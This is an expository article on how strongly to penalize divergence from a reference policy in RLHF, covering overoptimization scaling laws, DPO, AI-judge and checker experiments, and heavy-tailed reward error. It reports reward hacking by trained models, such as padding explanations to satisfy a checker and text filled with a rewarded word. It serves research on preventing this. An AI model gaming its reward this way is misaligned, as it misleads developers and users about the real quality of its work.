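# How strongly to regularize toward a reference policy when the reward's error is unknown

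## What is being chosen when a penalty toward a reference policy is set?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare several answers to the same prompt, and developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then changes the language model so that its answers score higher. If this training goes too far, the scores keep improving while the text gets worse. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists the usual symptoms: repeated text, sudden switches of language, strings of special characters, and reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a badly wrong answer. Most developers therefore subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model departs from the version they started with.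 They have to choose the size of that penalty, usually without knowing how much to trust the scores.

A *policy* is the language model regarded as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The *reference policy* is the fixed starting model, usually one that developers have already fine-tuned on good examples. The *proxy reward* is the score that training optimizes, whether it comes from a reward model, an AI judge or an automatic checker. The *true reward* is what the designers want and cannot measure cheaply. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a physician's review of a drafted clinical note, which is too expensive to collect for every draft produced in training. The *reward error* of an answer is its proxy reward minus its true reward, so it is positive when the proxy overrates the answer.

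Human judgments can themselves be a proxy. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. The models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and labelers preferred their summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the labelers were using copying as a quick check for accuracy. The reward model had therefore learned the labelers' preferences, which were not quite what the researchers wanted it to learn.

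### The objective and its solution

Take a single prompt. Write p(y) for the probability that the reference policy gives answer y, and q(y) for the probability under the policy in training. The *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) of q from p is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)],

where the sum runs over all answers. It is the average, over answers drawn from the trained policy, of the logarithm of how much more likely training has made them. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. A policy that always gives an answer to which the reference assigned probability 0.01 is log 100, or about 4.6 nats, away from it. The measure is not symmetric: in this direction it charges heavily for putting weight on answers that the reference almost never gives, and charges little for abandoning some answers that the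 reference does give.

Writing R(y) for the proxy reward, the training objective is

J(q) = E_q[R] − β KL(q‖p),

the expected proxy reward minus β times the divergence. The *penalty coefficient* β is the proxy reward given up per nat, and a larger β means more caution. Its inverse, 1/β, is the *optimization pressure*. (Notation varies between papers. Dandapanthula and colleagues, for instance, use β for the pressure.)

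This objective has an exact solution, and the short proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows where it comes from. Rewrite R(y) as β log exp(R(y)/β) and move it inside the logarithm of the penalty:

J(q) = −β Σ q(y) log [q(y) / (p(y) exp(R(y)/β))].

The product p(y) exp(R(y)/β) does not sum to one, so call its sum Z and divide by it:

q_β(y) = p(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z.

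Substituting this back gives

J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q‖q_β).

Z does not depend on q, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest when q equals q_β. The probability of each answer under q_β is its reference probability multiplied by exp(proxy reward/β), then renormalized.

Under this formula, the odds between any two answers are their reference odds times exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference in their proxy rewards, so adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. But if the proxy overrates one answer by e, that answer's odds against a correctly scored one are exp(e/β) times too high. The penalty coefficient β therefore determines how much a given reward error changes the policy's behavior. An error of 4 multiplies the odds by about 3.8 at β = 3, by 55 at β = 1 and by almost 3,000 at β = 0.5.

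Real training only approaches this solution. Ziegler and colleagues tested a case where they could estimate the optimum by reweighting samples from the reference policy. After two million training episodes, they found a significant gap between the trained policy and the optimum. Longer training closed most of it.

### A penalty and a budget

Some developers prefer to fix a *KL budget*: maximize the expected proxy reward subject to KL(q‖p) ≤ Δ. This looks like a different choice, but it has the same family of solutions. The standard method for a constrained problem is to attach a price λ, the Lagrange multiplier, to the constraint and maximize

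E_q[R] − λ (KL(q‖p) − Δ).

For a fixed λ, the term λΔ is constant, and the remaining terms form the penalized objective with β = λ. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that the budget problem has a unique solution of the same exponential form, with the strength set so that the divergence equals the budget.

Unless every answer has the same score, each β gives one value of the divergence and each attainable value comes from one β. This is because, as the pressure 1/β rises, the expected proxy reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the proxy reward under the current q_β, and the divergence rises at 1/β times that rate. Dividing the first rate by the second gives β, so β is also the rate at which expected proxy reward increases per additional nat of divergence. A large enough divergence budget does not bind, because the policy can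 already put all its weight on the top-scoring answers without exceeding it.

Fixing the penalty coefficient β and fixing a divergence budget differ in practice. Doubling every proxy reward halves the effective penalty at a given β but leaves a budget's meaning unchanged, so a value of β means little without the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues normalized their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 over reference outputs. They also found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, so in some experiments they raised β by up to 2% per step when the divergence was above a target and lowered it by up to 2% when it was below. Their targets were 6 nats for vividly descriptive text and 10 for cheerful text. Yang and colleagues impose the budget on each prompt separately, whereas a single β across all prompts lets the policy move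 further on prompts where the proxy rewards vary more between responses.

### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference policy gives an ordinary answer with probability 0.90, a good one with probability 0.09, and a long one, full of confident detail, with probability 0.01. The proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 3. The true rewards are 0, 1 and −1, because the detail in the long answer is invented. The proxy reward is correct for the ordinary and good answers and too high by 4 for the long one.

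At β = 1, the multipliers are exp(0) = 1, exp(1) = 2.718 and exp(3) = 20.09. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these gives 0.900, 0.245 and 0.201, which sum to Z = 1.346. Dividing by Z gives 0.669, 0.182 and 0.149. The expected true reward is 0.182 − 0.149 = 0.033. For q_β, the divergence equals the expected proxy reward divided by β, minus log Z, which is 0.630 − 0.297 = 0.333 nats. The other rows are calculated the same way.

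| β | Ordinary | Good | Long | KL (nats) | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference (no training) | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.120 | 0.080 |
| 3 | 0.855 | 0.119 | 0.026 | 0.014 | 0.197 | 0.093 |
| 2 | 0.823 | 0.136 | 0.041 | 0.040 | 0.259 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 0.669 | 0.182 | 0.149 | 0.333 | 0.630 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.161 | 0.119 | 0.720 | 2.838 | 2.280 | −0.602 |

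The expected proxy reward keeps rising down the table. The expected true reward rises a little, peaks near β = 2.2 at a divergence of about 0.03 nats, and then falls. Below about β = 1.3, it is lower than it was before training. Rising proxy reward with falling true reward is called *overoptimization*, and experiments with real language models have found similar curves.

The turn happens because the odds of the long answer against the good one grow as exp(2/β). Under light pressure, the good answer gains more probability than the long one because it started with nine times as much, but once β falls below 0.91, the long answer is more likely. Any β that makes the good answer more likely raises the long answer's probability by a larger factor, because the proxy ranks the long answer higher. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*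 (2026) makes this point against relying on the penalty, arguing that a smaller region around the reference limits the damage a wrong proxy can do, but that training inside the region still maximizes that proxy.

### Why the best β is hard to know

A designer who knew the true rewards could read the best β off the table, but would not need a proxy. Suppose the true value of the long answer changes while everything the designer can see stays the same. If the answer's detail is accurate and worth the 3 points that the proxy awards, there is no reward error, so the expected true reward equals the proxy column and less penalty is always better. If the detail is dangerously wrong and worth −3, the expected true reward is 0.060 at the reference, 0.042 at β = 3 and 0.013 at β = 2, and every finite β does worse than keeping the reference policy. The best penalty can therefore be zero, moderate or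 infinite depending on one number, even though the reference policy, the proxy rewards and the course of training are identical in all these cases.

Checking a sample of answers can easily miss the problem, since a hundred draws from the reference policy contain no long answer 37% of the time. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyze a more general version, in which the reference policy produces bad outputs with a small probability ε. Good outputs have reward 0 under both the true reward and the proxy, while bad outputs have a true reward of −1 and a proxy reward of γ > 0. The proxy's mean squared error over reference outputs is ε(1 + γ)², which is only 0.04 when ε is 1% and γ is 1. Yet with those values, q_β puts most of its probability on bad outputs once β falls below about 0.22. A proxy can therefore look accurate on the reference policy's outputs and still be unsafe to optimize with a small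 β.

### Other reasons for a penalty

If the proxy reward were exact, the penalty would not be needed to protect against reward error, and β should be zero if that were its only purpose. Developers might still want a penalty because it serves several other purposes.

One purpose of the penalty is to keep text fluent. For a single answer y, it adds β log p(y) − β log q(y) to the reward, where p is the reference policy and q is the policy being trained. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes the first term as a reward for text to which the reference policy assigns high probability, and which is therefore fluent. It describes the second as an entropy bonus, which rewards the trained policy for spreading its probability over many answers. For their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only the style and relied on the KL term to keep the continuations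 coherent and on topic. They would have needed that term even with a perfect measure of style. In this case the divergence is part of the true objective, so the best β has a minimum that doesn't depend on the reward's error.

The penalty can also preserve diversity, which is a separate purpose from guarding against errors in the reward. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives both purposes for the term, which is meant to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model saw in training. The effect of preserving diversity on performance seems to depend heavily on the task. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), a small model trained at β = 0.3 on a task called PantryPlan kept its answers varied and solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts, slightly more than a rival method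 that rehearses past solutions. At the same β on a task called MathIR, it solved 20.7%, against 81.6% for the rival. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) offers a plausible explanation: staying close to a capable starting model preserves useful variety, while staying close to a weak one hinders learning.

A KL penalty also does not guarantee diversity. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that under weak regularization, or when correct answers all earn the same reward, the optimal policy itself is often concentrated. By the formula for q_β, answers with equal rewards keep their reference odds, so a correct answer that is rare under the reference policy stays rare relative to a common one.

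A penalty can also protect abilities that the new reward does not measure. Lambert reports that Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal could predict how much a model forgot of its earlier tasks from how far it had diverged from the initial model, measured on the new task alone (R² = 0.96).

A penalty toward the reference can also stabilize training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a family of reasoning models, reports that a KL term was effective when RLHF runs collapsed early. This purpose overlaps with that of a trust region, which limits how far one update may move the policy from the previous policy. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) distinguishes the two: the trust region steadies the updates, while the pull toward the reference preserves prior knowledge and restrains exploitation of the reward.

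*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) separates some of these functions by keeping the entropy bonus and dropping the reference policy. The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model drifted steadily from its starting point and became severely overoptimized, even with very tight limits on each update. Well-tuned runs with the full KL penalty stayed close to the reference.

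## How does true reward change as the policy moves away from the reference?

In the three-answer example, expected true reward rose a little and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference. Testing whether real language models follow the same curve is expensive because each point requires many human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of human judges. Most later work on the question starts from the curves they found.

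### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used the setting of InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following version of GPT-3, and treated the score from its 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They used this *gold* model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer with the higher score. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, keeping a tenth of the pairs for validation. The gold model thus replaced the human labelers who would ordinarily supply the preferences.

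They optimized a policy, usually of 1.2 billion parameters, against one proxy at a time and tracked both scores. They used two methods. The first was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy. Most PPO runs had no KL penalty, and in those that did, the penalty acted like early stopping. The second was best-of-n sampling, which doesn't train the policy but draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means harder optimization.

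The divergence of best-of-n from the reference has a simple formula. Suppose no two answers tie, and let u be the fraction of reference answers that score below a given answer. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, its density is n·u^(n−1), which is also the factor by which selection has made such an answer more likely. The divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density, where log u averages −1/n, so

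KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Picking the best of 1,000 answers moves the policy about 5.9 nats from the reference, and picking the best of 60,000 moves it only about 10. Real answers can repeat or tie, which makes the divergence smaller, so *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the formula as an upper bound.

### The two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measured distance as d = √KL. The square root is natural because, close to the reference, a small change in the policy alters expected reward in proportion to its size but alters the KL divergence in proportion to its square. They tried various functions and settled on these two for the gain in gold score:

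- best-of-n: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b are positive and are fitted separately for each method. (The paper calls them α and β, but its β is not the penalty coefficient.) The constant a sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and b sets how fast the benefit declines.

True reward peaks where its derivative with respect to d is zero. For best-of-n, this means a − 2b·d = 0, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, it means a − b·log d − b = 0, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gain is b·exp(a/b − 1).

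The paper plots the constants without printing their values, so these numbers are only illustrative. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, which is 4 nats, or n of about 150. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, reinforcement learning peaks at d = e² ≈ 7.4, or about 55 nats. If b is actually 10% larger, the best-of-n peak falls from 4 nats to 3.3, but the reinforcement learning peak falls from 55 nats to 32, because it depends exponentially on a/b. A small error in the fitted constants can therefore make a reinforcement learning budget far too large or too small.

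The loss in true reward from such an error depends on whether the policy ends up short of the peak or past it. At x times the peak distance, the policy keeps a fraction x(2 − x) of the peak gain with best-of-n and x(1 − log x) with reinforcement learning, for any a and b.

| KL as a multiple of KL at the peak | Best-of-n: share of peak gain | Reinforcement learning: share of peak gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
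| 1/4 | 75% | 85% |
| 1/2 | 91% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 | −195% | 0% |

Stopping at a quarter of the divergence where true reward peaks loses 15 to 25% of the possible gain. At four times that divergence, the loss is 39% under reinforcement learning and 100% under best-of-n. If these curves hold, a designer who can locate the peak only to within a factor of four should err toward too little divergence.

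There is decent evidence that the best-of-n curve holds in this setting. Gao and colleagues chose its form from data up to n = 1,000 before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, where the gold scores followed the prediction. The reinforcement learning curve is less well supported. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right very near the reference. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) makes the slope finite, but that version extrapolated worse.

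*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) proves a result for small divergences, where the second curve is wrong. For the exactly optimized policy q_β, the gain in human rating there is approximately A·√KL + B·KL. A is √2 times the product of the human rating's standard deviation and its correlation with the proxy. B depends on how good the answers are at the extremes of the proxy's range, which can't be determined from the correlation alone. When B is negative, the curve has the shape that Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n.

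### What moves the peak

Larger proxies did better in Gao and colleagues' runs, where b fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, they could use the same a for every proxy size, so the whole improvement came from the smaller b, which makes true reward peak higher and farther from the reference.

More comparisons also helped, though the constants did not follow a simple rule. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Training for four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, while one pass over 8,000 raised it substantially. According to the paper, the similar threshold across proxy sizes contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal results and may be peculiar to this setup.

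A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimization, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is surprising because a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's flaws sooner. The comparison covers only two policy sizes, though, and Gao and colleagues say that none of their models was capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

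Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found a cleaner rule for data. They repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-n up to 8,192. Their theory treats the true rewards of answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A budget of K nats allows roughly a choice of the best among e^K answers. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers, of which only a fraction p are relevant to a new prompt, and it holds no information about the rest. The best of N normal draws exceeds the mean by about σ√(2 log N), and the smaller of the two limits binds:

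gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The budget should then grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats. Beyond that budget the bound levels off, which doesn't itself imply that true reward will fall.

In the experiments with the smallest proxy, the peak gold gain followed √(log M) with R² = 0.992. A line in log M fitted almost as well (0.990), while √M (0.803) and M (0.571) fitted much worse. Returns therefore diminish sharply, but the fits do little to determine the exact form. The trend held when random noise flipped a third of the labels. It also appears from 600 comparisons onward, which suggests that the threshold near 2,000 may be specific to the older reward models. Aouad and colleagues tested selecting and reweighting sampled answers, but did not test trained policies.

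Data collected during training should help more than the same amount of data collected beforehand. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of retraining the proxy k times during training, assuming that a and b stay constant and that distances add up across rounds. At a given total distance d, the gold score rises by b·d·log k, so each doubling of k adds the same amount. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, reports that Wolf and colleagues found slower overoptimization with repeated retraining, and smaller gains with each round.

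### Why a KL budget does not transfer between methods

PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and also more before the gold score began to fall. Best-of-n's divergence grows only with log n. Under PPO without a penalty, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, because each update starts where the previous one ended.

Many of the changes that training makes also don't affect the reward. If a policy drifts toward a different but equally good phrasing, its divergence rises while the proxy and true reward stay the same. Best-of-n avoids this because it changes an answer's probability only according to its proxy rank. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* shows that, for an idealized source of text, the divergence per symbol between best-of-n and the optimal policy q_β goes to zero as outputs get longer. Actual training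 falls well short of q_β. When Choi and colleagues trained a model by a preference method, it achieved about half the gain that q_β would have at the same divergence.

A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to choosing the best of 60,000 answers in best-of-n, but perhaps only to an early stage of training in PPO. A KL budget tuned for best-of-n will probably be too tight for PPO, and a PPO budget applied to best-of-n could permit severe overoptimization. A small divergence also doesn't guarantee a small change in behavior, since a few targeted changes can have a large effect. Gao and colleagues found the two methods easier to compare by proxy score. On that scale, PPO started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores but eventually reached a higher peak gold score.

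### Overoptimization without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for q_β shows that if a policy q is optimal for some reward, that reward equals β log[q(y)/p(y)] plus a constant. DPO adjusts the policy until these implied rewards fit the comparisons. Since there is no separate proxy to optimize against, one might hope that DPO avoids overoptimization.

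In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of the regularization strength β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy diverged further from the reference. With a small β, the best model often came after a quarter of one pass through the data, and further training made it worse.

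Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, the best-of-n form, fitted about as well. The evidence that true reward rises and then falls is therefore stronger than the evidence for either formula.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to the comparisons covering a tiny part of the possible answers and the loss not constraining the rest. Suppose there are three answers, and the reference policy gives the first two equal probability. One labeler prefers the first to the second, and another prefers the second to the first. Any policy that keeps those two equally likely then minimizes the DPO loss, including one that puts nearly all its probability on the third answer, which nobody has rated.

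Model size mattered much more here than it did for Gao and colleagues. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from the reference and got worse almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization. This is probably because a DPO policy is also its own reward model, so using a smaller policy also makes the proxy worse.

### AI judges and automatic checkers

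Many developers now use a language model to judge answers, often against a rubric, which is a list of criteria written for the prompt. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models such a judge's score as the sum of true reward, bias, and noise. It treats hacking as the case where optimization increasingly exploits the bias.

Several experiments with these judges also find that true reward rises and then falls. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on a weaker judge's scores and regularly graded them with a stronger judge from another company. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's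 score fell by about 22 points from its peak. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on grade-school math using a judge that had the correct answer to each problem, and the model's true reward still collapsed.

A better judge can delay the decline in true reward, possibly past the end of training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model against a weak judge and a strong one. The weak judge agreed with a panel of three frontier models on about 83% of medical criteria, and the strong judge on about 92%. On a separate medical benchmark, the weak-judge run peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the strong-judge run was still improving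 when training ended.

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to how high true reward will peak when a policy is trained with that judge. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason before their verdict with judges that answer at once, using both to train story-writing models. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter gold model on existing stories, but in seven of eight matched settings, the policies they trained reached a lower peak score under that gold model.

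The same study tested five values of β from 0.1 down to 0.002. The smallest, which gives the weakest regularization, produced the highest gold rating, although 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. However, these runs stayed within about 1 nat of the reference, so they probably ended before any downturn in the gold rating.

When the reward comes from an automatic checker, the change in true reward depends on what the checker gets wrong. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which they could compute the true reward exactly. A model explains why an access-control rule allowed or blocked a request, and a program works out which features of the request determined the decision. Training on the exact reward raised it from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. Training on a checker that tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine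 the decision lowered the true reward to 0.667, while the checker's score ended at 0.940. The model had learned to pad its explanations, citing eight features when three were enough. But training on a checker that confused some related features raised the true reward to 0.844 in one run and 0.806 in another.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports a case where a flawed checker did almost no harm. Zhang trained small coding models with no KL penalty, rewarding them either for passing the usual few tests per problem, which accept some wrong programs, or for passing a much larger set. After 400 steps, the main model trained on the weak tests scored only 0.20 percentage points lower on new problems than the version trained on the larger set, and both had improved. The weak tests did reward wrong programs, but the untrained models already produced the same ones, and the rate at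 which the tests rewarded them stayed flat throughout training. Ackermann and colleagues note that some recent training reports omit the penalty with rule-based rewards, and this result may help explain why that can be harmless. The experiment covers models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on short problems, and longer training or larger models might still lead to exploitation of the weak tests.

These judge and checker experiments show that the hump is common with current models but not inevitable. Because they mostly track true reward against training steps, they don't show how many nats the policy can move from the reference before true reward starts to fall.

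### What a gold model can stand in for

A gold model gives an answer the same score every time and costs little, so researchers can score the best of 60,000 answers, which they could hardly do with human labelers. It is a reasonable substitute for people when studying how a reward model departs from the labels it was trained on, but it can't show how those labels depart from what people actually want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Labelers may pick answers that only look right, as Ziegler and colleagues' labelers did when they rewarded copying, and the curves don't include such errors.

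Gold scores can also be wrong. One prompt in Gao and colleagues' experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers, a sponge, was correct and had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 30,000, a pothole, had a higher gold score of 0.55. In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated checkpoint opened with the same line. In Mahmoud and colleagues' strong-judge run, rubric scores kept improving, but judges who saw no rubric preferred the model from before training, which was more concise and more often factually correct.

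If the proxy and the gold model share a weakness, answers that exploit it get high scores from both. The gold score then peaks later than true reward does, so a KL budget based on that peak is too large. This is a concern for Gao and colleagues' curves, because their proxies had the same architecture as their gold model. The opposite error can also occur if a gold model gives good answers low scores because they are unfamiliar. Yang, Guo and colleagues point out that a constant bias could not make the gold score fall while the proxy score rises, but concede that a bias that changes with the policy could.

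Arunkumar and colleagues' padding result is important because they compute the true reward directly, so its fall cannot be an artifact of a gold model. Evidence from people is more limited. Choi and colleagues used human ratings and predicted the early part of the curve well, but they tested their formula only within 0.1 nats of the reference. In that range, it can show the gain beginning to level off but not whether a downturn will follow.

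## Which kinds of reward error make caution necessary, and when does a KL penalty fail?

In most of the experiments above, true reward eventually fell as training continued. But in one simple case even a large reward error is harmless, and the dangerous errors are easiest to understand by how they differ from that case.

### Independent Gaussian error

Suppose that, over answers drawn from the reference policy, the true reward V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ_V. Let the proxy be U = V + X, where the error X is independent of V and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ_X. The proxy's variance is then σ_U² = σ_V² + σ_X², and its correlation with the true reward is r = σ_V/σ_U.

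Reweighting by exp(U/β) shifts a normal distribution without changing its width, so under the optimal policy q_β the proxy has mean σ_U²/β and the same variance as before. The divergence between two normal distributions of equal variance is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance. Because the reweighting depends only on U, this is also the divergence of the whole policy:

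KL = σ_U²/(2β²).

The expected proxy reward is therefore σ_U√(2·KL). On average, a fraction r² of any rise in the proxy is true reward, and since r·σ_U = σ_V,

expected true reward = r²·σ_U·√(2·KL) = r·σ_V·√(2·KL).

True reward never falls as the policy moves further from the reference. With r = 0.5 and σ_V = 1, a policy 8 nats from the reference has gained 8 points of proxy reward and 2 points of true reward. At 32 nats, it has gained 16 points of proxy reward and 4 of true reward. The formula matches the leading term that Choi and colleagues derived for small divergences, but here it holds at every divergence.

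The fraction r² comes from a result that Gao and colleagues prove for the expected true reward given a proxy score u. With both means at zero, it is

E[V | U = u] = u·σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_X²).

It also holds approximately for an error of any shape, if the error stays within a narrow enough range. Selecting on the proxy therefore selects partly for true reward and partly for noise, in proportion to their variances. If this were the only problem, the gold score in their experiments would have risen steadily with the proxy score, but it fell, so there must have been another cause. They mainly suspect that optimization produced answers unlike the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and continue to reward length after it has stopped helping.

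### Light tails and heavy tails

The error above is harmless more because it is independent of the true reward than because it is normally distributed. Since exp(U/β) is exp(V/β) times exp(X/β), when V and X are independent q_β reweights the true reward exactly as it would if the proxy were perfect. The error increases the divergence but doesn't change the expected true reward at a given β. In the Gaussian case, it is σ_V²/β, whatever the size of σ_X.

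*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) states the general result that if the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then expected true reward grows without bound as β falls to zero. "Light-tailed" must mean here that tail probabilities shrink faster than any exponential. If the probability that the error X exceeds x shrinks only like exp(−x/b), the average of exp(X/β) is infinite once β falls to b, and q_β no longer exists.

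A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than exp(−ax) for every positive a. Power laws and the log-normal distribution are examples. If the proxy U is heavy-tailed, the average of exp(U/β) is infinite at every β, so no optimal policy exists, however large the penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies then achieve arbitrarily high expected proxy reward with arbitrarily small divergence from the reference.

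The proof constructs these policies directly:

1. Choose a high threshold t, and let s be the small probability that an answer from the reference policy scores above it.
2. Raise the total probability of those answers from s to c/t, for some constant c, keeping their relative odds. Scale down all other answers to make room.
3. The expected proxy reward rises by at least about c, because a share c/t of answers now scores more than t.
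4. The divergence is at most about (c/t)·log(1/s). Under a heavy tail, log(1/s) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases.

c can be any number, so the gain in proxy reward has no limit. The table gives the divergence in nats for c = 10 under three tails.

| Threshold t | Share of answers above t | Power-law tail, s = t⁻³ | Exponential tail, s = exp(−t) | Standard normal tail |
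| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 5,000,000 |

With the power law, the same gain of about 10 points becomes almost free. With a normal tail, it becomes absurdly expensive.

The true reward does not increase in the same way. Another of their theorems shows that the mean of a light-tailed quantity can change only slightly when the divergence is small. So if the true reward is light-tailed under the reference policy and errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, these policies are no better than the reference. This part of the argument doesn't require the error to be independent of the true reward.

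The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues describe them as one family among the high-scoring policies. They think it more likely that the proxy reward and the divergence would both grow during training, in which case true reward might grow too. They are more worried about runs that hold the divergence at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Suppose a policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the proxy, and how extreme each exploit is. With the divergence fixed, it can make its exploits more extreme by exploiting less often or by lowering the quality of its ordinary answers. Once the expected proxy reward is very large, lowering quality sacrifices far less of that reward than exploiting less often does.

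They observed a crude version of this with an artificial error. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with PPO, treating a reward model's score as the true reward and adding a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the" to form the proxy. They adjusted the KL penalty during training to target a divergence of 0.5 nats, but the proxy reward still passed one billion and the text filled up with "the".

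Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, made real scores heavy-tailed by raising their magnitudes to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping their signs. With a KL penalty at β = 1, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. It was much more stable when they replaced KL with higher-order Rényi divergences, which more heavily penalize making a few answers vastly more likely. The chi-squared penalty is closely related to the Rényi divergence of order 2. Their transformation doesn't change the ranking of answers, so it could not affect best-of-n. Under a KL penalty, however, a careless rescaling can cause this collapse even if the reward model ranks answers as well as before.

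Best-of-n also has trouble with heavy-tailed error, because as n grows, the highest-scoring answer is increasingly likely to be the one with the largest positive error. Kwa and colleagues simulated independent true rewards and errors. The true reward's standard deviation was twice the error's whenever the error's was finite. With normal error, true reward rose steadily up to n = 65,536. With log-normal or Student's t errors, it began to decline at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000 in five of six cases, or a KL divergence of about 3.6 to 5.9 nats. With an extremely heavy-tailed Lévy error, selection never raised true reward much.

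### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

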